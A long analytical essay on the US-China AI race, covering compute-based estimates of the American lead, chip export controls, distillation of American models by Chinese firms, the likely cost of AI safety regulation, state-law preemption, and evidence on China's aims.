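But most published lags are measured backward, from today's Chinese model to the American model it equals. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 cares about how long one country needs to develop the other's capabilities, and that time is still unknown for today's best American model. If Chinese progress slowed tomorrow, the backward-looking lag would not show it until later.

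Release dates also distort estimates of the lag. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that American companies often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out, so it adds about two months to the American lead.

Developers' claims about their own models deserve more skepticism. When the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it called the model comparable to the best American ones. An American and British government assessment put it about six months behind in cyber skills, according to CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. A rival, Z.ai, later reported that its GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software flaws, slightly above the 83.8% it reported for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* notes that nobody had independently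 verified the result and that it came from one test among several.

### What a compute lead should be worth

There is a simple way to convert an advantage in compute into months. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor g each year in both countries, and one country always has k times as much as the other. The country behind reaches any given level when its own compute has grown k-fold, so

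lead in years = ln k / ln g

With fivefold growth a year, a tenfold advantage equals ln 10 / ln 5, or about 1.4 years (17 months) of growth. This is more than twice the lag that Epoch measures.

In a similar calculation reported by ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimated that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead. With fivefold annual growth, the formula gives almost 21 months. To get 13 months, growth would have to be about 13-fold a year. One way to reconcile the two figures is to include improvements in algorithms. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become 2.6 times as efficient each year, effective compute grows 13-fold, and the follower makes up a given shortage of chips sooner.

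The answer also depends heavily on which advantage goes into the formula. The table shows the answer at both growth rates for the ratios analysts have published. The last ratio comes from 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

| What is compared | American advantage | Lead if g = 5 | Lead if g = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, by location | 5 times | 12 months | 8 months |
| AI compute supplied since 2022 | 7 times | 15 months | 9 months |
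| Planned investment in 2026 | 7.5 times | 15 months | 9 months |
| Compute available to the top laboratories | 16 times | 21 months | 13 months |
| Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 | 26 times | 24 months | 15 months |
| All AI compute that each country's industry makes | 50 times | 29 months | 18 months |

The fourth row is closest to what the formula needs, because laboratories, not countries, train models. But the two smallest entries are near the measured lag of seven months, or nine with ChinaTalk's correction for release dates, so someone who trusts those rows has little discrepancy to explain. The case that Chinese developers must be getting a great deal of help from America therefore depends partly on which row one uses.

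The formula also assumes that both sides use the same methods, devote the same share of their compute to their largest models and grow equally fast. A Chinese company that put a larger share of its chips into one model could be closer than the table implies.

### Why China's models are closer than its chips suggest

Access to American chips is part of the explanation. 80,000 Hours describes how four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025, each carrying a suitcase with 15 hard drives of training data, to train a model on about 300 rented servers full of Nvidia chips. ByteDance uses a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent rents from the American company Oracle. Chinese firms also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards this year that are meant for gaming and design and fall just under the legal limits. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two-thirds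 of Chinese AI compute.

China has much more compute than it makes because of these chips. They don't explain why its models are more advanced than the 16-fold ratio predicts, because that ratio already includes chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad.

Once an American laboratory shows that a technique works, others can copy it without repeating the failed experiments. They often learn about it from papers, blog posts or staff who change jobs. Datasets and training exercises that are very expensive when new also get cheaper within months. ChinaTalk compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider behind the leader saves energy by facing less wind.

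Chinese engineers have made real gains in efficiency. But Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that a company with less compute finds it harder to run experiments, so there is no obvious reason why it should discover better algorithms faster than a rival with more. When it publishes a better algorithm, the rival can use it too.

Distillation is the most disputed explanation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the word now means training a model on another model's outputs, but once meant, more narrowly, training it to match the probabilities that the other model gives to each possible answer.

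In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a hard problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. American firms now spend more than half their compute on this and related techniques. Distillation saves compute because a follower can collect the successful answers and skip most of the attempts. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model and raised its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

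Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. Toner (2026), a policy researcher, described the case to a Senate committee. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five companies in five months, most of them from Alibaba. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, which is the accuser, and they measure how much the companies collected, not how much they gained from it.

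The Institute for Progress estimates the gain at about 6.5 months, half of the 13-month lead. By the formula above, that is equivalent to having four times as many chips. The estimate relies on a few experiments like DeepSeek's, which show that a small model can learn a lot from a much stronger one. They provide less evidence on whether a large model near the frontier can do the same.

In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks people have overstated the effect of distillation. He grants that a frontier model's outputs are a very good way to start teaching a new model to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

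A test of this disagreement is under way. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try harder to detect copying, and Anthropic says early evidence points to a fall of 90 to 99% in the data that distillers collect. If these barriers hold, the Chinese lag should grow by several months on the Institute for Progress's view and hardly change on Beren's. They may not hold, because middlemen resell access to Claude, and customers who use a model to write software need to see the code and the steps it takes, which are worth copying even without the reasoning.

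It matters for pacing that the lag between Chinese and American models was measured while both countries were advancing. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part that China produces itself and a part that comes from America through distillation, smuggled chips, spying and so on. The American part would shrink if there were fewer new American models to copy. A country that is seven months behind may therefore be unable to overtake in seven months.

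### What the export controls changed

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. It also restricted the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which computed about as fast as its best chips but were legal because their links were slower. A year later the department closed this loophole by dropping the link-speed test. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at arithmetic but had excellent memory. In December 2024 the United States also banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China.

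In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell even the H20. It agreed in July to let sales resume, but hardly any followed. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. When Commerce Secretary Lutnick said China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best product, senior Chinese officials took it as an insult, according to UDN, and regulators privately told companies to stop buying.

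The same thing happened with the H200. In January 2026 Washington approved sales on the condition, described in Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, that they wouldn't reduce the supply for American customers, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying them. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so three million of them would also have roughly doubled China's stock, as estimated by ChinaTalk.

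The Chinese market for AI chips has changed a great deal since 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Nvidia's share has fallen to zero, according to its chief executive, that Huawei expects 60% more revenue from AI chips this year, and that the price of Huawei's newest chip has risen by about 20% because factories can't meet demand. The Nvidia figure includes only the company's official sales of AI chips, not smuggled or rented ones.

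Training has shifted to Chinese chips more slowly than sales have. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to run on Huawei's chips from launch, but running a finished model is easier than training one. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them. Some companies now claim to have trained models on Chinese chips. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines.

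Several of these changes have causes besides the export controls. Beijing had been subsidising chip factories for years before 2022. Nvidia's fall to zero after the H20 and H200 decisions was partly Beijing's choice. Chinese developers are also short of money as well as chips. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan attributes their lack of compute to both export controls and limited capital.

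Spending figures give a rough estimate of the controls' effect. If Chinese companies could buy any chip at the American price, their planned investment would still get them only about one-seventh as much compute as American companies. With g at 13, a sevenfold ratio corresponds to a nine-month lead, while the 16-fold ratio corresponds to 13 months. By this estimate, the controls account for about four of the 13 months. This is probably too low if Chinese companies would have invested more with better chips on sale, and too high if they would have bought them mainly to run existing services.

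Two narrower cases give stronger evidence of cause and effect. When Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits for exports of AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%. Some smugglers may have moved to other routes, but such a large drop so soon after the rule is hard to attribute to anything else. In the second case, Huawei is using slower substitute memory in half its chips while the ban on memory is in force, which suggests that it can't get the memory it wants.

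### Two readings of DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones on many reasoning tests. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. Commentators have since used R1 to argue both that the chip export controls failed and that they work.

On one reading, the shortage of chips forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. DeepSeek said it had trained the model R1 is based on for about $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. It saves computing power by using only a small part of the model for each word. Export controls also gave Huawei a captive market. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* links Chinese chips to the spread of efficient open-weight models and describes a possible world in which AI development centres on China.

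The other reading is that R1 appeared before the controls had much effect. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could sell legally for about a year. The $6 million covered only chip rental for the final training run, not earlier experiments, salaries or the cost of owning a cluster. According to Just Security, OpenAI says DeepSeek employees wrote code to harvest the outputs of American models and hid their access through outside services. If so, part of the efficiency came from computing that other companies had done.

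Later events fit the second reading better. A year after R1, prominent figures in China's AI industry were lowering expectations of overtaking the United States, and eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) attributes this to the gap in compute. Liang himself says China can't make enough chips. The first reading is still partly right. Scarcity can make engineers more inventive even if they still fall behind, and Huawei might be a much smaller rival to Nvidia today if Chinese companies had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips.

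### Whether compute has decided who leads

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and the United States has had most of the world's AI compute throughout. This fits the compute argument, but it is only one comparison between two countries. The United States also had more investment and a head start, and either could explain both its lead and its large stock of chips.

Comparisons between companies are less clear-cut. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rented much of theirs, so owning chips clearly isn't what matters. Meta used its own chips and had far more compute than DeepSeek, but its Llama 4 models still disappointed many developers that year. A great deal of compute is apparently necessary for a laboratory to reach the frontier, but it isn't sufficient.

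Compute is a better guide to who leads than to the size of the lead. The 16-fold advantage should give a lead of 13 to 21 months, but the measured lead is seven to nine months. Anthropic thinks that stopping smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Under the formula, 12 months is plausible, but 24 months would require a 25-fold advantage (about Nvidia's margin over Huawei) if g is 5, or a 169-fold advantage if g is 13.

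The logarithm in the formula also limits how much a building programme can extend the lead. Doubling America's compute while China's stayed the same would add only three to five months and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the Institute for Progress is right about distillation, stopping it would add more than six months, as much as quadrupling America's compute.

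## Evidence on whether safety rules cost a country its lead

In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI testing a few hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead". He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. According to *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), it invites companies to submit powerful new models for government tests 30 days before release, down from 90 in the first draft.

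*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) is the fullest attack on the premise that regulation loses the race. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls his target the "Regulation Sacrifice". It is the belief that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than oversight could, so a country should win first and write the rules later. He argues that this makes sense only on three assumptions:

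1. A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that rivals can't soon erase.
2. Rules impose costs or delays large enough to matter in the race.
3. Reaching the frontier first adds more to security than hurried, lightly supervised deployment takes away.

### A durable lead and a gain in security

Abiri disputes the first assumption by citing the shrinking gap between American and Chinese test scores. During 2024, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 on a general knowledge test and from 24.3 to 1.6 on a mathematics test. Scores converge when tests are easy, so the seven-month lag is a better measure. He is still right that no American lead has lasted long so far. But past scores can't rule out the runaway advantage that Amodei thinks self-improving AI may bring.

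A short lead also leaves less room for delay. Abiri says the lead is too brief to be worth protecting, while *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter essay, defended regulation by arguing that America was far enough ahead of China to adopt guardrails even if they slowed innovation. Anyone who uses both defences has to explain how the lead can be both large and brief.

Abiri's security worries are fake news and cyberattacks in the next year, biological weapons within three years, and, after that, AI that nobody controls. He argues that deregulation removes the defences against each, such as labels on AI-made images, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and tests before release. Most of these measures wouldn't slow a training run, so a country could adopt them and still race. Labels also do little to stop foreign propagandists who ignore the law.

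He answers people who want democracies to build advanced AI first by saying that rivals would soon have copies. He cites the weights of Meta's Llama 3, which he says leaked within days. Meta published those weights itself, and the model that leaked was an earlier one, in 2023. Neither case shows how long a company could keep its weights from rivals if it guarded them.

### Lessons borrowed from other industries

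Abiri gives the most evidence against the second assumption, but little of it is about AI. He relies heavily on the Porter hypothesis, which holds that well-designed environmental rules can push companies into innovations that more than repay the cost of complying. According to Abiri, Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb's meta-analysis of 58 studies found that such rules consistently encourage innovation.

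Cohen and Tubb (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, analysed 103 publications and found little consensus in the field. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, pooled 58 papers and found a positive effect, but the effect was on green innovation. The OECD calls the evidence on the Porter hypothesis inconclusive.

Pollution rules predictably lead to more inventions for reducing pollution. By analogy, AI safety rules should lead to better safety methods, but those wouldn't keep a country ahead in capability. Abiri also credits California's zero-emission rules with the rise of Tesla. Those rules made other carmakers need what Tesla sold, whereas a law that requires safety tests creates no comparable demand for more capable models.

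His financial example is the "regulatory sandbox", in which the British financial regulator lets companies test new products under supervision. Firms in the sandbox got authorisation 40% faster than usual, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The regulator chooses which firms to admit, so they may have been better to begin with. The faster authorisation also suggests that the ordinary process must have been slowing companies down.

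Abiri also cites IBM's report that common standards for recording data's origin cut the time it needs to clear outside data by 58%, though IBM was describing its own programme. In a survey, 57% of institutional investors said regulatory clarity would do most for growth, but the survey was about digital assets such as cryptocurrency. These examples make it plausible that good rules can impose little burden, but they don't measure the burden of any AI safety law.

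### The bills beside a training run

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much of its lead the United States would lose because of safety rules. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law. Together, these would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the document that sets out how their models should behave. They would also bar developers from retaliating against whistleblowers, and require them to test whether a model could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon and to tell the government if it could.

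Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already run such tests. Alexander estimates their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and assumes a large company would spend $25 million on the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the total closer to 1%. The laws advocates want next, for outside audits and for tracking the location of chips, might add another 1%.

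The $25 billion cost of a run was a forecast. If a run cost $2.5 billion instead, the tests alone would add 1% to that cost, and the laboratories' wider estimate would come to 10% of it.

In Alexander's terms, a country that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best would, under the safety laws, train one about 9.8 times as large. That is a loss of three to five days by the formula that converts compute into time, ln k / ln g. He compares this with the effect of selling China advanced chips, which the Institute for Progress projects could cut the American advantage from at least tenfold to about twofold. By the same formula, going from tenfold to twofold would lose between seven and a half months and a year, roughly 80 times the loss from the safety laws.

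Alexander goes further and suggests that safety laws might help the United States in the race. Chip tracking would expose smugglers, and requiring companies to describe how they protect their model weights might make the weights harder to steal. The first benefit is fairly certain if the tracking works. The second is less certain, because a company could comply with the law by accurately describing poor security.

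### When a rule costs months

Alexander treats delay as part of the cost of training, which is reasonable for paperwork but not for a pause. The table below compares several measures against an American lead of seven months. It assumes that China keeps up its pace and that each country's training compute grows by a factor of 5 to 13 a year.

| Measure, if only the United States adopts it | Loss to the American lead |
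|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | 3 to 5 days |
| Rules that add 10% | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Ten separate rules that each add 10% | 4½ to 7 months |
| A month of tests before each release, while training continues | 1 month, once |
| A month's wait before each training run, with two runs a year | 2 months every year |
| A 12-month licence before each release | 12 months in released models |
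| A six-month pause in training | Up to 6 months |

The premise that safety rules make a country lose its lead is false for the bills that Alexander describes and close to true for a pause that one country adopts alone. The pause might shorten the American lead by less than six months, since Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to copy. Alexander answers that hardly anyone is asking for a pause that leaves China out. He quotes Pause AI, the most extreme group he discusses, as wanting a treaty that China also signs.

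The effect of licensing on a country's lead depends on how long reviews take. Abiri presents drug approval as a success because the median review at the US Food and Drug Administration fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process, partly by letting the agency charge fees. That is a good argument for funding regulators properly. But if companies had to wait 9.9 months before releasing each model, the delay would still be as long as the whole measured lead. The developer could keep using the unreleased model for its own research, so the country would lose customers sooner than it lost capability.

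### China narrowed the gap under strict rules

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, points out that China has had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and has largely caught up with the United States in that time. The Chinese government began by regulating recommendation algorithms in 2021 and now has more than half a dozen binding national regulations on AI.

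The most important Chinese rule, from 2023, requires companies to register generative AI models and test them before offering them to the public. The tests include thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, such as subverting the state, and a model has to answer at least 90% of them "correctly". Companies must also screen the training data. Sheehan says the rule slowed companies at first. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses. Abiri reports that regulators held back ERNIE Bot, a chatbot from the search company Baidu, for about six months.

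The delays got shorter as regulators gained experience, and 346 services had registered by March 2025. Sheehan credits a method that Chinese officials call "small, fast, flexible", in which they issue a narrow rule quickly, work out the details with companies, and reuse the same tools in the next rule.

Sheehan thinks money, researchers and compute matter far more than either country's rules, and that they also explain why American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year. He doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up. His comparison refutes the claim that a country with heavy AI rules must fall behind, but it can't show that the rules didn't slow China down, because nobody knows how fast its companies would have moved without them. China was also behind, so it could make up for lost time by copying, which the leader can't do.

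The 2023 rules apply to services for the public, so a Chinese laboratory can train any model before it asks for approval. This makes the rules much more like a test before release than a pause. Beijing also seems to have thought that stricter rules would hurt its AI industry, since it dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft. Abiri cites that change as evidence that China sacrifices regulation too, but elsewhere calls it a myth that the Chinese AI industry is lightly regulated. Both claims can be true if Beijing regulates political content strictly but relaxes rules that would slow development.

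### Europe's lag has other explanations

Opponents of regulation more often point to Europe. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The European Union has a strict privacy law (the GDPR), a law restraining the largest online platforms, and the AI Act of 2024, and it has no company at the frontier of AI.

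In response, Abiri cites Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia. Bradford grants that these laws impose real costs, especially on small firms, but blames most of Europe's lag on shallow and divided capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, restrictive immigration and rigid labour markets. Of these, access to capital most clearly affects AI, because a developer has to raise billions before it has much to sell.

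High electricity prices are another disadvantage for European companies. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that they paid two to three times as much as American companies. The European market is large, but it has 24 official languages and many national rules, so a start-up often has to expand one country at a time.

The timing is also evidence against regulation as the main cause. American internet companies dominated Europe long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, and the AI Act came more than a year after GPT-4. Britain and Japan have no equivalent of the AI Act, yet neither has an independent company at the frontier. DeepMind was founded in Britain, but Google bought it in 2014.

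Regulation may still have made things worse. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found in 2022 that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR and that launches of new ones fell by half. Some of the lost apps may have been bad for privacy, but a drop of that size suggests a rule covering everyone who handles data can deter many small developers. A law on training frontier models would apply to only a few companies.

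### Conflicting laws, small firms and rules that grow

American Global Strategies (2026), a consultancy co-founded by Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien, argues the opposite, calling overregulation a major handicap for American AI and Chinese industry "very lightly regulated". It warns that companies will invest less if they constantly have to redesign how they comply, and that state laws are making policy inconsistent. Much of its evidence concerns permits for power lines, factories and data centres, which an AI safety law doesn't cover.

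The economics writer Pethokoukis (2026) asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had released the first powerful chatbot in late 2022, with American efforts a year or two behind. The scenario vividly shows why people care about the lead, but it doesn't help determine which rules would cause the United States to lose it.

The complaint about state laws has more evidence behind it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. At a debate in December 2026, its president, Matt Schruers, said some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they may collect to do so (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He expects some small services to leave states where complying is too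 difficult.

Alexander shares part of this worry. He thinks Colorado's 2024 AI Act was a bigger threat to American competitiveness than any safety bill. Schools, hospitals and businesses that used AI to make decisions would have had to assess it for discrimination every year, notify the people affected and hear their appeals. Such a rule applies to thousands of organisations that could decide not to use AI, and Alexander expects China to compete mainly by putting AI to use. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026, before it took effect, so nobody can measure how it would have affected competitiveness.

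Most measurements of the cost of regulation come from fields other than AI. Abiri himself cites estimates that the Dodd-Frank Act added more than $50 billion a year to banks' expenses. In one survey, 90% of small banks said their compliance costs had risen, and many stopped offering mortgages or other products.

Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a CCIA estimate that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the group's guess about how much state laws slow adoption.

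Frontier safety bills usually spare small firms. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, would have covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties would have applied only to those earning at least $500 million a year. But a fixed computing threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. A developer whose training runs are at a tenth of the threshold and grow fivefold a year would reach it in about 17 months. The revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heaviest duties.

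Rules can also get stricter after they pass. Amodei first supported disclosure laws and now wants tests that a model can fail, and Alexander lists what advocates will ask for next. Someone could reasonably oppose a cheap law because it may lead to an expensive one. But rules don't always get stricter. Colorado, Beijing and the White House each weakened a rule or a draft when companies or officials objected.

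### Whether federal law should override the states

Technology companies mostly want Congress to replace the state laws with a single national standard. This would rely on preemption, the principle that federal law overrides conflicting state law. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July.

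The administration then tried to override state AI laws without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and he made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some state laws, including Colorado's original act. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither a president nor an agency has the power to cancel a state law.

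The White House also opposed Utah's HB 286. It called the bill "unfixable" in February 2026, and the bill died in the state senate after clearing a committee without dissent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill would have required public safety plans, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection. California already required much of this from the same companies, so they could presumably have reused most of the paperwork. The bill's sponsor, Republican Doug Fiefia, later unseated a sitting state senator.

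In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan circulated a draft bill that would have suspended state AI laws for three years. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter from 203 state lawmakers also opposed the suspension, and Fiefia, who signed it, says three years is "a lifetime in AI".

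Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from adding duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

In November 2026 Trahan proposed replacing the proposed federal override of state laws with a minimum standard, so that stricter state laws would survive. She hasn't published the full text. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, which makes her proposal more likely to pass. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress. By early December 2026 no federal statute had overridden the state laws.

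A federal minimum would leave companies with much of the variation they complain about, since each state could still go further. Keith reports that EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts settle any direct conflicts. That would give companies a strict, nearly uniform standard. Conflicting laws are a reason to have the same rules everywhere, but those rules could be strong or weak.

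## Studies of China's aims and of how the race argument spread

Supporters of the 2025 ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. This warning assumes that China is trying to win the same contest. Chinese leaders might want the world's strongest AI industry, or they might want to build superintelligence before anyone else and use it to dominate. There is plenty of evidence for the first aim and much less for the second, though a government with the second aim would have reason to hide it.

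### What Chinese planners ask for

Chan (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, testified in April to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. He said that Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that makes many industries more productive, and that they aren't aiming at AGI. He cited the national AI plan of 2017 and the newer "AI Plus" initiative, which direct AI into manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, education and government services.

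The official targets fit this reading, because China could meet them with models far short of superintelligence. When the State Council, China's cabinet, set out AI Plus in August 2025, it called for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

Chan describes Chinese companies as running several races of their own: to make models cheaper, to get more people to use them and to put AI into machines. The robot maker Unitree says it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots last year. AI for robots is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

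Chan attributes these choices to Beijing's priorities and to a shortage of chips and capital. The shortage makes his testimony less reassuring, because a country that lacks the means to race to AGI looks much like one that doesn't want to. He says the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and AGI. Chinese leaders therefore have good reason to compete in other areas for now, and they might change their minds once their factories can supply enough chips.

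Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, makes the stronger claim in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025) that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). Amadori and colleagues reproduce a passage that makes the same case, on the grounds that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win and the companies racing to AGI are mostly American ones racing each other.

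Public statements are good evidence of who promotes the race story but weaker evidence of whether it's true, because a rival could race without talking about it. Rendall and colleagues are more careful on this point, and write only that China isn't obviously trying to reach superintelligence first "at any rate in public".

### Evidence that China wants more

The State Council's 2017 plan was the first document to alarm American officials. In it, the council set the goals of bringing China's AI industry to a "world-leading level" by 2030, as quoted by Futurism, and of making the core of that industry worth more than a trillion yuan by then. The plan shows that China wants to lead, but it came out five years before ChatGPT, and its targets are those of an industrial policy. Chinese planners often set such goals. According to Chan, in 2014 they had also decided to lead the world in every major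 part of the chip industry by 2030.

Later statements are harder to interpret, partly because of translation. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, called for attention to the development and risks of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and a month later Beijing's city government published measures to promote it. The phrase is the usual Chinese term for AGI, but *tongyong* also means "general-purpose", so the Politburo may have meant ordinary chatbots that can do many tasks.

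Chinese companies are clearer about their aims. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described superintelligence as the eventual goal. Alibaba's spending is modest for that goal. It plans to invest about $53 billion over three years, or roughly $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025.

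A company's ambition isn't national policy in either China or America, but it matters more in China because the Chinese Communist Party could take over a successful laboratory without much resistance. If Alibaba or DeepSeek came close to building superintelligence, the government wouldn't have to start its own project.

Chinese officials have also recently begun to discuss very powerful AI, mostly as a danger. In September 2026 the government published the third edition of its AI safety framework. Enikos.gr's *Κίνα*, a Greek report based on the Guardian's coverage, lists the framework's new concerns, which include autonomous agents, cyberattacks using more powerful models, and still hypothetical self-improving AI. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* adds that the framework includes monitoring for progress beyond human expectations and control. The same month, the minister of state security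 published an essay on six risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime, according to Semafor's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

These warnings make it hard to argue that Chinese leaders regard advanced AI as science fiction, but they don't show whether the leaders will slow its development or try to get ahead. An official who thinks AI might escape human control has a reason to slow down, but one who thinks it might threaten the party's rule also has a reason to want the party to have the best AI.

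### Beijing's answer to the slowdown proposals

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for a worldwide slowdown in frontier AI development and said it would need China's cooperation. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, responded that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

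In the remarks that the state news agency printed, Guo didn't say whether China would slow down. The ministry refused more plainly in MixNews' *Китай не поддержал идею замедлить развитие искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a Latvian report in Russian that relays NBC News, saying that countries shouldn't hold back technological progress and should work together on its risks. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause that American companies design. He explains that AI is a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not asked for a slowdown either, according to Mint.

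This is fairly good evidence that China would keep going if American companies asked it to stop on terms like Amodei's, but poor evidence that China wants to dominate the world, because those terms were bad for China whatever its aims. Amodei also asked Washington to tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, and wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible. A government that cared only about factory robots would also have rejected those terms.

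Global Times, a state-backed newspaper, interviewed experts who made this objection. Ma Jihua, who follows the telecommunications industry, said that a leader struggling to stay ahead wants its rivals to slow down. Ma predicted that no company would slow down, since each wants only the others to do so. But the experts also saw an attempt to contain China in the opposite position of House Speaker Mike Johnson, who had ruled out a moratorium because it would help China. If these experts consider both slowing down and speeding up hostile, no pace the Americans choose for themselves would seem friendly to them.

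There may still be room for agreement. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have more in common than people might assume, Enikos.gr reports. Xi Jinping devoted a speech in Shanghai in July 2026 to a "just and equitable system" for governing AI, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026), though such speeches do not commit anyone to limiting training.

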